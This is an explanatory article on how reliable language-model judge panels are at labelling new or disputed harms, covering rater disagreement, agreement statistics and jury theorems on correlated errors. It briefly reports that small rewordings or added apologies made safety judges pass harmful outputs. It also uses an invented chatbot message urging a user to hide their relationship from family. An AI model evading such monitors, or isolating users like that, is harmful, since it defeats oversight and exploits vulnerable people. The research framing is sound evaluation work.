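# Reliability of language-model panels that label new and disputed harms

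## What a harm-labelling panel is and what reliable can mean

A harm-labelling panel is a group of language models, called judges, that each assess the same piece of content against a written rule, plus a procedure that combines their verdicts into one label, usually "harmful" or "benign". The trained model that a judge runs on is its base model, and several judges can share one. Companies and researchers build panels because people cannot read everything that needs a label. They still use human raters to check the panel, normally by comparing its output with a reference label, which is the verdict of most raters. People often dispute the reference label when the content is of a new kind.

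An invented post can illustrate the steps. A woman uses a companion chatbot, a program that plays a friend or partner over weeks of conversation. She tells it that her sister worries about how much time she spends on it, and it replies, "Let's keep us a secret from your family. They would only try to take me away." She posts a screenshot to a forum that bans "manipulation that harms a person". The moderators wrote that rule before anyone had posted conversations like this one.

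The forum's operator puts the rule, the text of the screenshot and a request for a verdict with a reason into a prompt, and sends it to three judges. Judge A returns "harmful" because cutting someone off from her family is a familiar form of control. Judge B returns "benign" because the message contains no threat and adults may keep a relationship private. Judge C returns "harmful" but gives little reason beyond the word "secret". The label is "harmful" by majority vote. Some operators add deliberation, in which the judges read each other's verdicts or arguments and may revise their own before the final vote. Judge B might then switch, making the vote unanimous. If the operator stores only the final label, nobody who uses it later can tell whether the judges split or Judge B switched.

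Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) ran a similar procedure in *AICompanionBench* on 2,123 real conversations with the companion app Replika, which users had posted to Reddit as screenshots. Twenty models sorted each conversation into one of nine categories, and the category with the most votes became the machine label. Eight of the categories were harms, including control and manipulation. The team took these eight from *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), a taxonomy of harmful chatbot behaviour drawn from real conversations.

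### Panel designs, their origins and their uses

Panels differ in where their members come from and in whether the members communicate:

- In a mixed panel, different base models vote.
- In a single-model panel, every member is a copy of one base model. The copies differ in the role their prompt gives them (a parent, a lawyer, a psychologist) or only in the randomness of their sampling.
- In a deliberating panel, which can be mixed or single-model, the judges see each other's output before the final vote.

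All of these grew out of work with single judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the method its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". They tested judgements of answer quality, not harm, and found that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that judges tended to favour whichever answer came first, and could rate an answer higher because it was padded.

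Later that year, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a single-model panel with deliberation in *ChatEval*. They gave copies of one GPT model different personas, let them discuss, and took a majority vote or an average. On 80 open-ended questions, a pair of GPT-4 copies matched the human verdict 63.8% of the time, against 61.3% for GPT-4 alone, a difference of two questions. For the weaker ChatGPT, the gain was five questions. When the copies all had the same role description, the panel did little better than one judge.

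Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had a different reason for using a mixed panel in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Judges tend to prefer text from their own model family, and the researchers hoped to dilute that preference by pooling three small models from three companies, each scoring alone. On three question-answering datasets, the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did, but its best member nearly matched the panel on two datasets and slightly beat it on the third. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky reported that by 2026 such juries had become a practical alternative to single judges, but that few studies had examined their statistics. They proved that a single corrupted judge can pull a plain average arbitrarily far off. Even sound judges can share errors, so *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) treats unanimity as weaker evidence than it looks.

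The labels are used in training data, filters and safety tests. For *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) used one judge's labels on simulated companion chats to build 17,703 examples, most of which went into training a guard model, a model that screens content for harm. For safety testing, the industry consortium MLCommons built *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark in which several evaluator models "function like a jury" and grade other systems' responses. Its designers tuned the jury to avoid misses (harmful content labelled benign) and accepted many false alarms (benign content labelled harmful). These false alarms are tolerable in a benchmark that grades most systems relative to a reference system, because they inflate the reference system's score too. A forum that used the same settings as a filter would delete many harmless posts.

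### What counts as a new harm

Here, a harm is novel to a judge when its form, its context or the rule governing it was absent from the cases used to train or check that judge. Emotional blackmail is ancient, for example, but it is novel to a judge that developers have tested only on insults and bomb recipes, so there is no record of how well that judge labels it.

With new wording, the harm and the rule stay the same and only the phrasing changes. The chatbot might write "your family doesn't need to hear about us" and never use the word "secret". Such changes can mislead judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes experiments in which small changes to harmful outputs led safety judges to label up to 100% of them as harmless. Another experiment found that adding an apology could have this effect.

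A new situation puts familiar words in a context that is new to the judge. For example, a request for secrecy means something different when it comes from a commercial product that profits from the user's attention than when it comes from a friend planning a party. Liao and colleagues tested guard models on companion chats, and two of the models, Llama-Guard-3-8B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, did not correctly place any example in the categories of control, manipulation, disregard or infidelity.

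A new rule can change how existing content should be labelled. If the forum bans chatbots from discouraging contact with relatives, posts that were acceptable yesterday are violations today. Adding the new rule to the prompt may not be enough to make a model apply it correctly. When Liao and colleagues did this, the accuracy of gpt-oss-safeguard-20B rose from 52% to 60%, but Llama-Guard-3-8B fell from 49% to 47% and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B from 55% to 52%. About 62% of the test examples were harmful, so a program that flagged everything would have been more accurate than all three. The reference labels came from another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

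### Why people fail to agree

Suppose five human raters see the invented post and split three to two. One may have misread the screenshot and thought the user wrote the message. Or the raters may have read carefully but been unsure how to apply the rule, which doesn't define what "manipulation" covers. Or they may all have understood both the post and the rule, but differed in how much weight they gave to an adult's privacy and to the danger of isolation.

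Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, call these causes operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. Careless work requires better training and quality control, a vague rule requires a rewrite, and principled disagreement requires a decision about whose view should count, which more careful rating cannot provide. A majority vote treats all three kinds of disagreement alike. Oesterling and colleagues concede that the boundary between a vague rule and a clash of values is blurry, because clarifying a rule often means taking a side.

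Experts can also disagree because their principles differ. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot responses to mental-health prompts with a shared rubric. Interviews afterwards traced their differences to coherent clinical philosophies: one psychiatrist prioritised safety, another prioritised keeping the patient engaged, and the third judged responses in their cultural setting.

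Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, treat a rating task as indeterminate when more than one label is defensible for an item. They also point out that a rater who finds both "harmful" and "benign" reasonable must still choose one, so two people with the same opinion can record different labels. For such an item, a unanimous panel does not show that the dissenting raters were wrong.

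### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, which Chehbouni and colleagues borrow from the social sciences, distinguishes reliability from validity. A panel is reliable if it gives the same verdict when asked again, or if another judge gives the same verdict. It is valid if the verdict measures the harm it is meant to measure. Random error reduces reliability, while systematic error reduces validity and can leave reliability unchanged.

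Suppose a panel's members all react to the word "secret", and the forum has now clarified its rule enough to settle these four messages.

| Chatbot's message | Label under the rule | Panel on Monday | Panel on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep us a secret from your family." | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| "Keep your sister's party a secret until Friday." | benign | harmful | harmful |
| "Your family doesn't need to hear about us." | harmful | benign | benign |
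| "Tell your family how you have been feeling." | benign | benign | benign |

The panel's labels are consistent on all four messages but match the rule on only two, the same number that coin flips would match on average. Running the panel again would not correct the errors.

Real judges show a milder form of this. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on spotting scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that left the correct verdict unchanged, but changed it after only 31.9% of the small edits that should have changed it. They would have scored well on a test of stability alone, though the same numbers should not be assumed for harm.

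Agreement can also mislead when a panel's models share a consistent bias. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a jury of three models from different companies that scored medical answers. The models agreed closely with each other but were consistently stricter than the panels of human experts. The researchers could detect this difference and calibrate for it only because they had 300 expert scores for comparison.

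Reliability also depends on what is repeated. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled Liao and colleagues' test set in a task that told it which behaviour to look for. When the team later gave the same model the more open task of a guard model, it matched those labels on 72% of the examples. The two tasks differed, so this was not a clean repetition, but it suggests how much a verdict can depend on how the question is framed. Agreement between copies of one base model under near-identical prompts is a much easier test to pass, and gives little indication of whether a different judge would agree.

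### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. When harm is rare, it can be high even if the labellers flag mostly different items. Suppose a panel and a human rater each label 100 posts, and each flags 10. They flag 4 of the same posts, and neither flags 84, so they agree on 88%. If each had flagged a tenth of the posts at random, they would still agree on 82% on average, because both would flag 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and neither would flag 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

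Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Verga and colleagues count anything above 0.8 as strong and above 0.6 as moderate, and note that opinions vary. Kappa also depends on the mix of items. If both labellers had flagged half the posts, the same 88% agreement would have produced a kappa of 0.76.

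For this reason, kappas from different tasks are hard to compare, even when the subject is the same. Liao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.95 between their judge and human annotators for labelling simulated companion chats as safe or unsafe. Ren and colleagues report 0.59 between a vote of twenty models and one annotator for labelling real screenshots using nine categories. Their annotator then reviewed the labels with access to the models' predictions, so the final reference labels are not independent of the panel.

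Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which the difference between 2 and 3 counts for less than the difference between 1 and 5. It can also fall below zero, as it did for Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, who reached −0.203 on one rating factor. Careless raters would tend to score near zero, so a clearly negative value suggests that raters systematically judged in opposite directions.

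Each of these numbers depends on the items being judged as well as on the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, computed KR-20, a standard coefficient of internal consistency, and got 0.5223 for one model's checklist verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how varied the answers were. Comparing the model's verdicts with correct labels was far more informative, showing that the judge accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those present.

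## Human rating studies: how people disagree about harm

Zhu could count a judge's errors because every checklist point was either in an answer or missing from it. Harm has no such answer key, so researchers usually use the majority verdict of three to five human raters instead. That verdict gives very little information about how many people would have chosen the other label. To find out, a group based mostly at Google Research ran a series of studies, known as DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), in which far more people rated each item.

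### Chatbot conversations with up to 104 raters each

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, drew two samples from 8,000 short conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For the first sample, 173 raters in the US and India divided up 990 conversations, so that each conversation got 60 to 70 ratings. For the second, 123 raters in the US each rated the same 350 conversations. The team dropped 19 of these raters for careless work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

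The design for the 350 conversations called for equal numbers of raters in twelve groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latine and White). The final pool was less even. Almost half of the raters (49) were Gen Z, and 13 identified as multiracial.

Raters judged only the chatbot's last reply. In the smaller sample, they answered 16 questions about it, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A "yes" to any question made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe", so two raters could reach that verdict while objecting to different things. Raters still found the reply safe in just over 60% of cases and unsafe in 33%, and were unsure in the rest.

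The company's trust and safety experts, who write the guidelines for raters, had also labelled the 350 conversations. Their labels differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%. A judge that matched the crowd perfectly would therefore miss many conversations that the experts consider harmful, and the crowd would find a judge that matched the experts too strict.

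This kind of split is easy to miss with only a few raters. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed 40 ratings for each of the 990 conversations. In about a quarter of the conversations, "safe" and "unsafe" each got between 15 and 25 votes. Three raters chosen at random from an evenly split population will all agree a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), and anyone who sees only those three votes will think the item is easy to label.

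### The "lynching tree" conversation

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) opens with one conversation from the smaller sample. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe, and 8 were unsure. Among White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the subject. The gaps by age (55% of Gen Z against 67% of Gen X and older) and gender (61% of women against 55% of men) were smaller.

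If those percentages held in the wider population, a reference label from only a few raters would depend mostly on who those raters were. A majority of five White raters would label the reply "unsafe" about 25% of the time, and a majority of five Black raters about 84% of the time.

But the percentages represent 9 of 25 White raters and 16 of 23 Black raters. Standard 95% intervals run from about 20% to 55% for the White raters and from 49% to 84% for the Black raters. If three people in each group had answered the other way, the gap would have shrunk from 34 points to 9. Homan and colleagues also picked this conversation as an illustration. Even if the two groups held identical views, about one conversation in fifty would show a gap this large by chance, which amounts to a few of the 350. The history of lynching makes their explanation plausible, but one conversation can't establish it.

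Homan and colleagues' analysis of the whole dataset is better evidence, covering 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and over 101,000 pairings of a rater with a conversation. If a strict rater judges 350 conversations, an ordinary regression would treat the ratings as 350 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group, even though they all reflect one person's strictness. The analysis instead used Bayesian multilevel models, which allow for ratings that cluster by rater and by conversation. It found that race and gender interact, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women, so adding up a separate "race effect" and "gender effect" would misdescribe these raters. The severity of a conversation affected the ratings of every racial group, especially those of Indigenous and South Asian raters. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so I would treat the result for that group as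 tentative, however many conversations they rated.

### Images, older users and clinicians

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended the approach to images. They recruited 637 raters across 30 groups (two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities) and showed them 1,000 images with the prompts that produced them. Raters used a five-point scale to score how harmful an image seemed to them and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

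Agreement beyond chance was low, at 0.24, partly because the team had deliberately chosen images on which an earlier group of policy-trained raters had disagreed. Ordinary images would probably produce more agreement.

The differences between groups were statistically significant but small. A randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man with probability 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black and White raters and 0.503 for Gen Z and Gen X. All three moved closer to 0.50 when the question was about harm to others. Knowing a rater's gender or age therefore barely helps predict a single rating.

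Broad categories can also hide more cohesive groups inside them. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. Black raters scored 1.12 overall, but the score was 1.39 for Black Gen Z raters, 1.30 for Black Millennials and only 1.06 for Black Gen X raters. A pool balanced by race but made up mainly of older people would have shown little of this pattern.

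*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same project, compared the diverse raters with the policy-trained ones, whom it calls experts. On chatbot conversations, the experts had been stricter than the crowd. On images they were often more lenient, especially about bias and stereotypes. For 25% of the images, most experts chose "safe" and the diverse pool chose "unsafe". The report suggests that this points to gaps in the policy, which may be right. However, the selection procedure favoured images that someone had submitted as unsafe and most of the experts had rated safe, so some of the reversal comes from how the images were chosen.

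By 2026 rating studies covered narrower harms. For *GrandGuard* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot safety for elderly users, 60 online participants rated 100 prompts and 100 chatbot replies, with 20 ratings per item. The researchers then compared the majority label for each item with the label they had intended. An item that split 11 to 9 counted the same as one on which all 20 raters agreed, so the published agreement figure could be the same whether raters were nearly unanimous or closely divided.

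Clinical training doesn't remove the disagreement. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of how concerning a chatbot's replies were. Two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at only 0.41. A language-model judge's ratings correlated with individual clinicians' ratings at 0.49, and the researchers concluded that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement.

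That comparison favors the judge more than it appears to, because two people's quirks affect the correlation between clinicians, but only one person's affect the correlation between a clinician and the judge. If the quirks are independent, a judge that reproduced the clinicians' shared view perfectly would correlate with a single clinician at √0.41, or 0.64. At 0.49, the judge follows the shared view fairly well but has clear room for improvement.

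### Separating values from mistakes

A difference between groups that persists over hundreds of items and many raters is unlikely to come from one rater being tired. It shows that a pool with a different mix of raters would have produced different labels. It doesn't show which group is right, because the ratings contain no independent fact about harm to check them against. The reason for the difference is also unclear, since a group might hold different values, know something that others don't, or read a question differently.

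Asking the same people again can help separate their views from their mistakes. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeated their study after four months, and 19 raters took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Each rater answered 25 questions about each of several hundred conversations, so ten contradictions is not many, but 3,199 is hard to explain without a lot of carelessness or a changed understanding of the task. However, a rater who misreads a question the same way both times will look as consistent as one who holds a sincere belief, and people can change their minds in four months.

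Quality control is difficult because a filter based on disagreement alone would remove people with unpopular views along with people who weren't reading. To find unreliable raters, Homan and colleagues first flagged those who disagreed with others unusually often, worked too quickly or too slowly, or repeated the same answer, then inspected them by hand before removing anyone. In their paper on the dataset, Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to tell sincere differences from rater error, bad task design and poor items.

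Researchers can also ask raters why they disagree. An OpenAI rating dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, includes a field on subjectivity with the answer option "The correct answer depends on a person's values or culture". Raters mark unacceptable replies separately from the replies they personally prefer. Asking about subjectivity relies on raters knowing why they disagree, but it adds only one question and can record a reason for disagreement that a vote alone omits.

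### What happens when raters talk

Discussion should settle some disagreements but not others. A colleague can correct a rater who misread the screenshot of the companion chatbot asking for secrecy, but two raters who understood it and differ in their values may still disagree after an hour of conversation.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, built a procedure that lets workers either resolve a disagreement or mark it as irresolvable. Online workers first classified texts alone, stated their confidence and highlighted their evidence. The system then put them in groups of three, with exactly one dissenter on each disputed text. Each group argued in a text chat over two rounds, and each member then privately chose one of the two original labels or a third option, "irresolvable". Nobody saw the others' revised answers until everyone had finished.

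Two of the design choices are worth copying. Workers with few disputes got filler tasks, so nobody could reduce their workload by guessing the popular answer at the start. The group also didn't have to produce a joint verdict, so a dissenter had no reason to give in just to finish. Schaekermann and colleagues point to research on juries in which requiring unanimity led to more conflict, more changes of verdict and greater confidence in the result. Confidence produced by the rules of the discussion is a poor reason to trust a verdict.

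The study used two tasks. Spotting sarcasm was fairly subjective, while deciding whether a sentence states a particular relation between a person and a place had known answers. A group's ability to resolve a case depended on how far apart its members were at the start, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed it. The study also added to the evidence that discussion can raise accuracy.

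*Cicero* (2019), a later system, let workers discuss the same kind of relation task live over several turns. This improved their accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for earlier systems in which people saw each other's general justifications but couldn't reply to them. Being able to answer a specific argument seems to matter. But these gains were measured against known answers. When three raters converge on "harmful", there is no answer key to show whether they corrected a mistake or followed the most persistent speaker.

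The annotation tool in *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) therefore measures ambiguity and disagreement separately. Ambiguous items get more context, while items on which people disagree go to discussion, which produces new guidelines. For the secrecy screenshot, the missing context might be an earlier message in which the user asked the chatbot to act out a forbidden romance, which raters could not have learned by discussing the screenshot.

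Guidelines don't always resolve disagreement either. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians rated chatbot replies to adolescents about mental health. Two calibration sessions helped them apply the rubric, but they still struggled to agree on the right balance between approaches to safety. The researchers believe the remaining differences reflect the clinicians' values, priorities and training, an interpretation based partly on Jafari and colleagues' interviews with three psychiatrists.

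### When a rater accepts both labels

All of this treats each vote as the rater's view, but a rater may have had to pick between two labels that both seemed reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call this forced choice, and propose asking instead for a response set, meaning every label the rater considers reasonable. With two labels, the set can be only "unsafe", only "safe", or both.

Suppose 100 people rate the secrecy screenshot. Thirty accept only "unsafe", 30 accept only "safe", and 40 accept both. The recorded result depends on which label those 40 choose when they can pick only one.

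| Labels the rater accepts | Raters | "Unsafe" votes if those who accept both pick it a quarter of the time | "Unsafe" votes if they pick it three quarters of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "unsafe" | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Only "safe" | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 |

A small difference in the instructions, such as "if in doubt, flag it", could be enough to flip the majority label from "safe" to "unsafe" without changing anyone's view of the screenshot.

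Error adds another layer. Suppose six of the 30 who would accept only "unsafe" on a careful reading skim the screenshot and conclude that only "safe" is reasonable. In the first scenario the "unsafe" vote then falls from 40 to 34. Guerdan and colleagues write the whole process as

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the distribution of considered views (30%, 30% and 40% in the example). The matrix E gives the probability that a rater with one considered response set reports another by mistake. The matrix F gives the probability of each forced choice from a given reported set. O is the resulting distribution of votes in the dataset.

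Researchers usually want θ but see only O, and even without errors, many different θ fit the same votes. A 60% vote for "unsafe" could come from the 100 people above, or from a group that really disagrees, with 60 people who accept only "unsafe" and 40 who accept only "safe". Collecting more forced choices makes the 60% more precise but doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

The "lynching tree" votes have the same problem. Perhaps 61 raters found "safe" indefensible, or perhaps many of them would have accepted either label. The "unsure" option doesn't distinguish these cases, since a person can be unsure because they don't know what a word means, or be sure that both answers are reasonable. Part of the racial gap could even come from the forced choice. If Black and White raters all had the views in the table but resolved the doubtful cases differently, one group could show 40% "unsafe"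 and the other 60%. Guerdan and colleagues' model excludes this possibility by assuming that raters with the same response set all choose with the same probabilities, though they acknowledge that real raters may violate the assumption. I know of no evidence that this explains the gap in DICES, but forced-choice data alone can't rule it out.

### How forced choice can select the wrong judge

The same effect can distort a comparison between judges. Imagine that human raters check 100 comments for toxicity. Only one label is reasonable for 60 of them, and either label is reasonable for the other 40. When forced to choose one label, the humans always call the doubtful 40 "not toxic". Judge X labels all 60 clear comments correctly and calls the doubtful ones "toxic". Judge Y labels only 45 of the clear comments correctly but calls the doubtful ones "not toxic", as the humans do. Judge X agrees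 with the human labels on 60 comments and Judge Y on 85, so a standard test ranks Judge Y higher, even though it made 15 real mistakes and Judge X made none.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, tested how much this matters with nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, covering toxicity and other properties such as relevance and factual consistency. In the worst case, the judge selected by its agreement with forced-choice labels performed 31% worse than the judge selected with response sets. This figure replaces the 34% in the first draft, which tested five models on toxicity alone.

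"Performed" here refers to two tasks that a judge might do afterwards. In content filtering, performance is how often the judge makes the same decision as the human population to block or allow an item. In prevalence estimation, it is how far the judge's estimate of, say, the share of toxic replies differs from the human one. Both depend on a chosen threshold, such as blocking an item if at least half of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label. In the screenshot example, 70 of 100 raters accept "unsafe", so a filter with that threshold would block the post in both scenarios, while a filter based on the majority of forced choices would block it in only one.

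In a revised draft, Guerdan and colleagues asked eight models for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item, and found that the gaps arise because models resolve doubtful cases very differently. On a task about the fluency of summaries, they estimated how often a judge that chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. On the same task, using one common measure of agreement to select a judge added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

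The main weakness of the experiments is their human data. The existing datasets held only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets, using a range of assumptions about how often people who picked one label would also accept the other. The experiments therefore show how badly selection can go wrong if people often accept both labels, but not how often people accept both when they label harm, which a forum operator would most want to know.

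Researchers can fix this fairly cheaply by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. If they already have a large forced-choice dataset, they can estimate F by collecting both kinds of answer for a small part of it. In the experiments, using 100 such paired ratings worked nearly as well as knowing fully how people choose. However, asking for response sets requires more thought from raters and probably costs more.

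### Labels that keep the disagreement

A dataset could record the distribution of ratings instead of a single label. For the "lynching tree" reply, this would be 59% unsafe, 34% safe and 8% unsure (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The distribution shows the size of the minority and lets each user of the dataset set a threshold, so a children's app can block a reply that a history forum allows. However, estimating it precisely takes many raters. If the true share is 60%, the estimate has a standard error of about 22 percentage points with five raters, 11 points with 20 and 5 points with 100. If the raters had to choose a single label, the distribution also still has all the ambiguity that Guerdan and colleagues describe.

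A set of defensible labels is simpler to use. The secrecy screenshot would get "safe or unsafe", and a judge would pass with either answer. Someone has to decide how much support makes a label defensible, because a few careless raters will put every label into every set if the threshold is low enough. Accepting more than one label also makes a test easier to pass. If half the items in a benchmark accept both labels, a judge that guesses at random will score 75%. Moderators can't use such a set to decide what to do with a post, but they can use it to find the posts that need someone to make a decision and take responsibility for it.

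A dataset can also label a conversation for a named population, such as "unsafe to most Black raters in the US sample" or "unsafe under the company's policy, according to its experts". The experts and the crowd differ on 34% of DICES conversations, and in those cases each label could accurately describe its own population's judgment. These labels require enough raters from each population, and the 23 Black raters in DICES are few for a verdict on any single conversation.

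It can also lead people to treat a group as if it had one opinion. Three in ten of the Black raters did not call the "lynching tree" reply unsafe, and on images gender shifted the odds only from 50% to 55%. For many uses, the relevant population will be defined by role rather than demographics, such as the forum's moderators, clinicians who treat teenagers, or people who talk to companion chatbots every day. Whoever writes the rule has to choose which of them should decide.

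## Theory: what votes are worth when judges share errors

Suppose the forum's operator has decided whose judgment counts, so every post has a correct label. The operator wants a panel of language models to reproduce those labels, and expects nine judges to make fewer mistakes than one. The mathematical argument for this is more than two centuries old, but it works only if the judges tend to make their mistakes on different posts, and nobody can check that from the verdicts alone.

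### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied groups that choose between two options by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his theorem with two conditions. Every voter must have the same probability of being right, and that probability must be above one half. The voters must also be independent, so that one being right makes the others no more or less likely to be right. If both conditions hold, the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, which avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

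If each judge errs on 10% of posts, independently of the others, a majority vote of three judges is wrong on 2.8% of posts. Exactly two judges err on 2.7% of posts (3 × 0.1² × 0.9), and all three err on 0.1% (0.1³). With nine judges, the majority is wrong only if at least five err on the same post, which happens on about 0.09% of posts.

The condition on competence matters as much as independence. If each judge is right about only 40% of posts of some new kind, the majority vote of three independent judges is right about 35% of them and that of nine about 27%, so adding judges makes the panel less accurate. A good overall record doesn't rule this out, because a judge can be right about 90% of all posts and still be wrong about most posts of one rare kind.

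When judges differ in accuracy, a majority vote can also be less accurate than the best judge. If two independent judges that err on 30% of posts join the judge that errs on 10%, the majority errs on 13.2%. In *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann report that the best voting rule weights each voter by competence. In this case, the best weights would let the strongest judge decide every post alone. Setting these weights requires knowing each judge's error rate.

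### Separate judges can share mistakes

Even if an operator runs the judges in separate sessions, so that none sees another's verdict, their votes may not be statistically independent. Votes that don't influence each other can still have common causes, such as shared evidence or concepts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to conclude that they are independent. Language-model judges read the same screenshot and rule, and they may have learned from much of the same text. If the person who posted the screenshot cropped out an earlier message that changes its meaning, the crop misleads every judge.

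Dietrich and List (2004) showed in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as a jury with shared evidence grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, which is usually below 1.

In a modified version of the worked example, all the judges copy a single draw on a random half of the posts, and that draw is wrong 10% of the time. On the other half they err independently, as before. Each judge still errs on 10% of posts overall. A majority vote of three judges is wrong on 10% of the copied half and 2.8% of the independent half, an average of 6.4%. Adding judges reduces only the errors on the independent half, so the overall error rate can't fall below 5%.

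The error correlation in this example is 0.5. Two of the judges are both wrong on 5.5% of posts (half of 10% plus half of 1%), which is 4.5 percentage points more than the 1% expected if their errors were independent. If they always erred together, the excess would be 9 points, and the correlation is the ratio of 4.5 to 9.

| Panel size | Majority errs, independent judges | Majority errs, half the posts copied | Effective votes, half the posts copied |
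|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% | 1.8 |
| No limit | approaches 0% | approaches 5% | approaches 2 |

Copying also makes unanimous verdicts less reliable. When three independent judges agree, they are wrong about one time in 700. In the copying panel, three judges who agree are wrong 5.8% of the time, and nine who agree are wrong 7.2% of the time. The rate is higher for nine judges because they all agree on the independent posts less often than three do, so more of their unanimous verdicts come from the copied half. If an operator sent only split votes to human reviewers, the reviewers would see 31% of the nine-judge panel's posts but only about 1% of its errors.

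Jury theorists have tried to keep the independence condition by conditioning on the common causes of error. On posts where the shared draw came out wrong, one judge's error then gives no further information about another's. But every judge is wrong on those posts, so the competence condition fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this a fundamental tension between the two conditions. Their theorem allows voters to be incompetent on some problems, as long as problems that lead voters toward the truth are at least as common as problems that mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy usually levels off below 100%, and for the copying panel the limit is 95%.

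### The effective number of votes

A standard formula from survey statistics converts the error correlation into a number of votes. Suppose k judges have errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average error contains k terms for the individual judges and k(k − 1) terms for the pairs:

Var(average) = [kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ²[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

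The average of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would do the same work:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, m approaches 1/r, so a correlation of 0.5 limits any panel to two effective votes. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. They count as 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.9), or 1.1, effective votes, and a thousand more evaluators would add about a hundredth of a vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies the formula to verdicts by coding each error as 1 and each correct verdict as 0.

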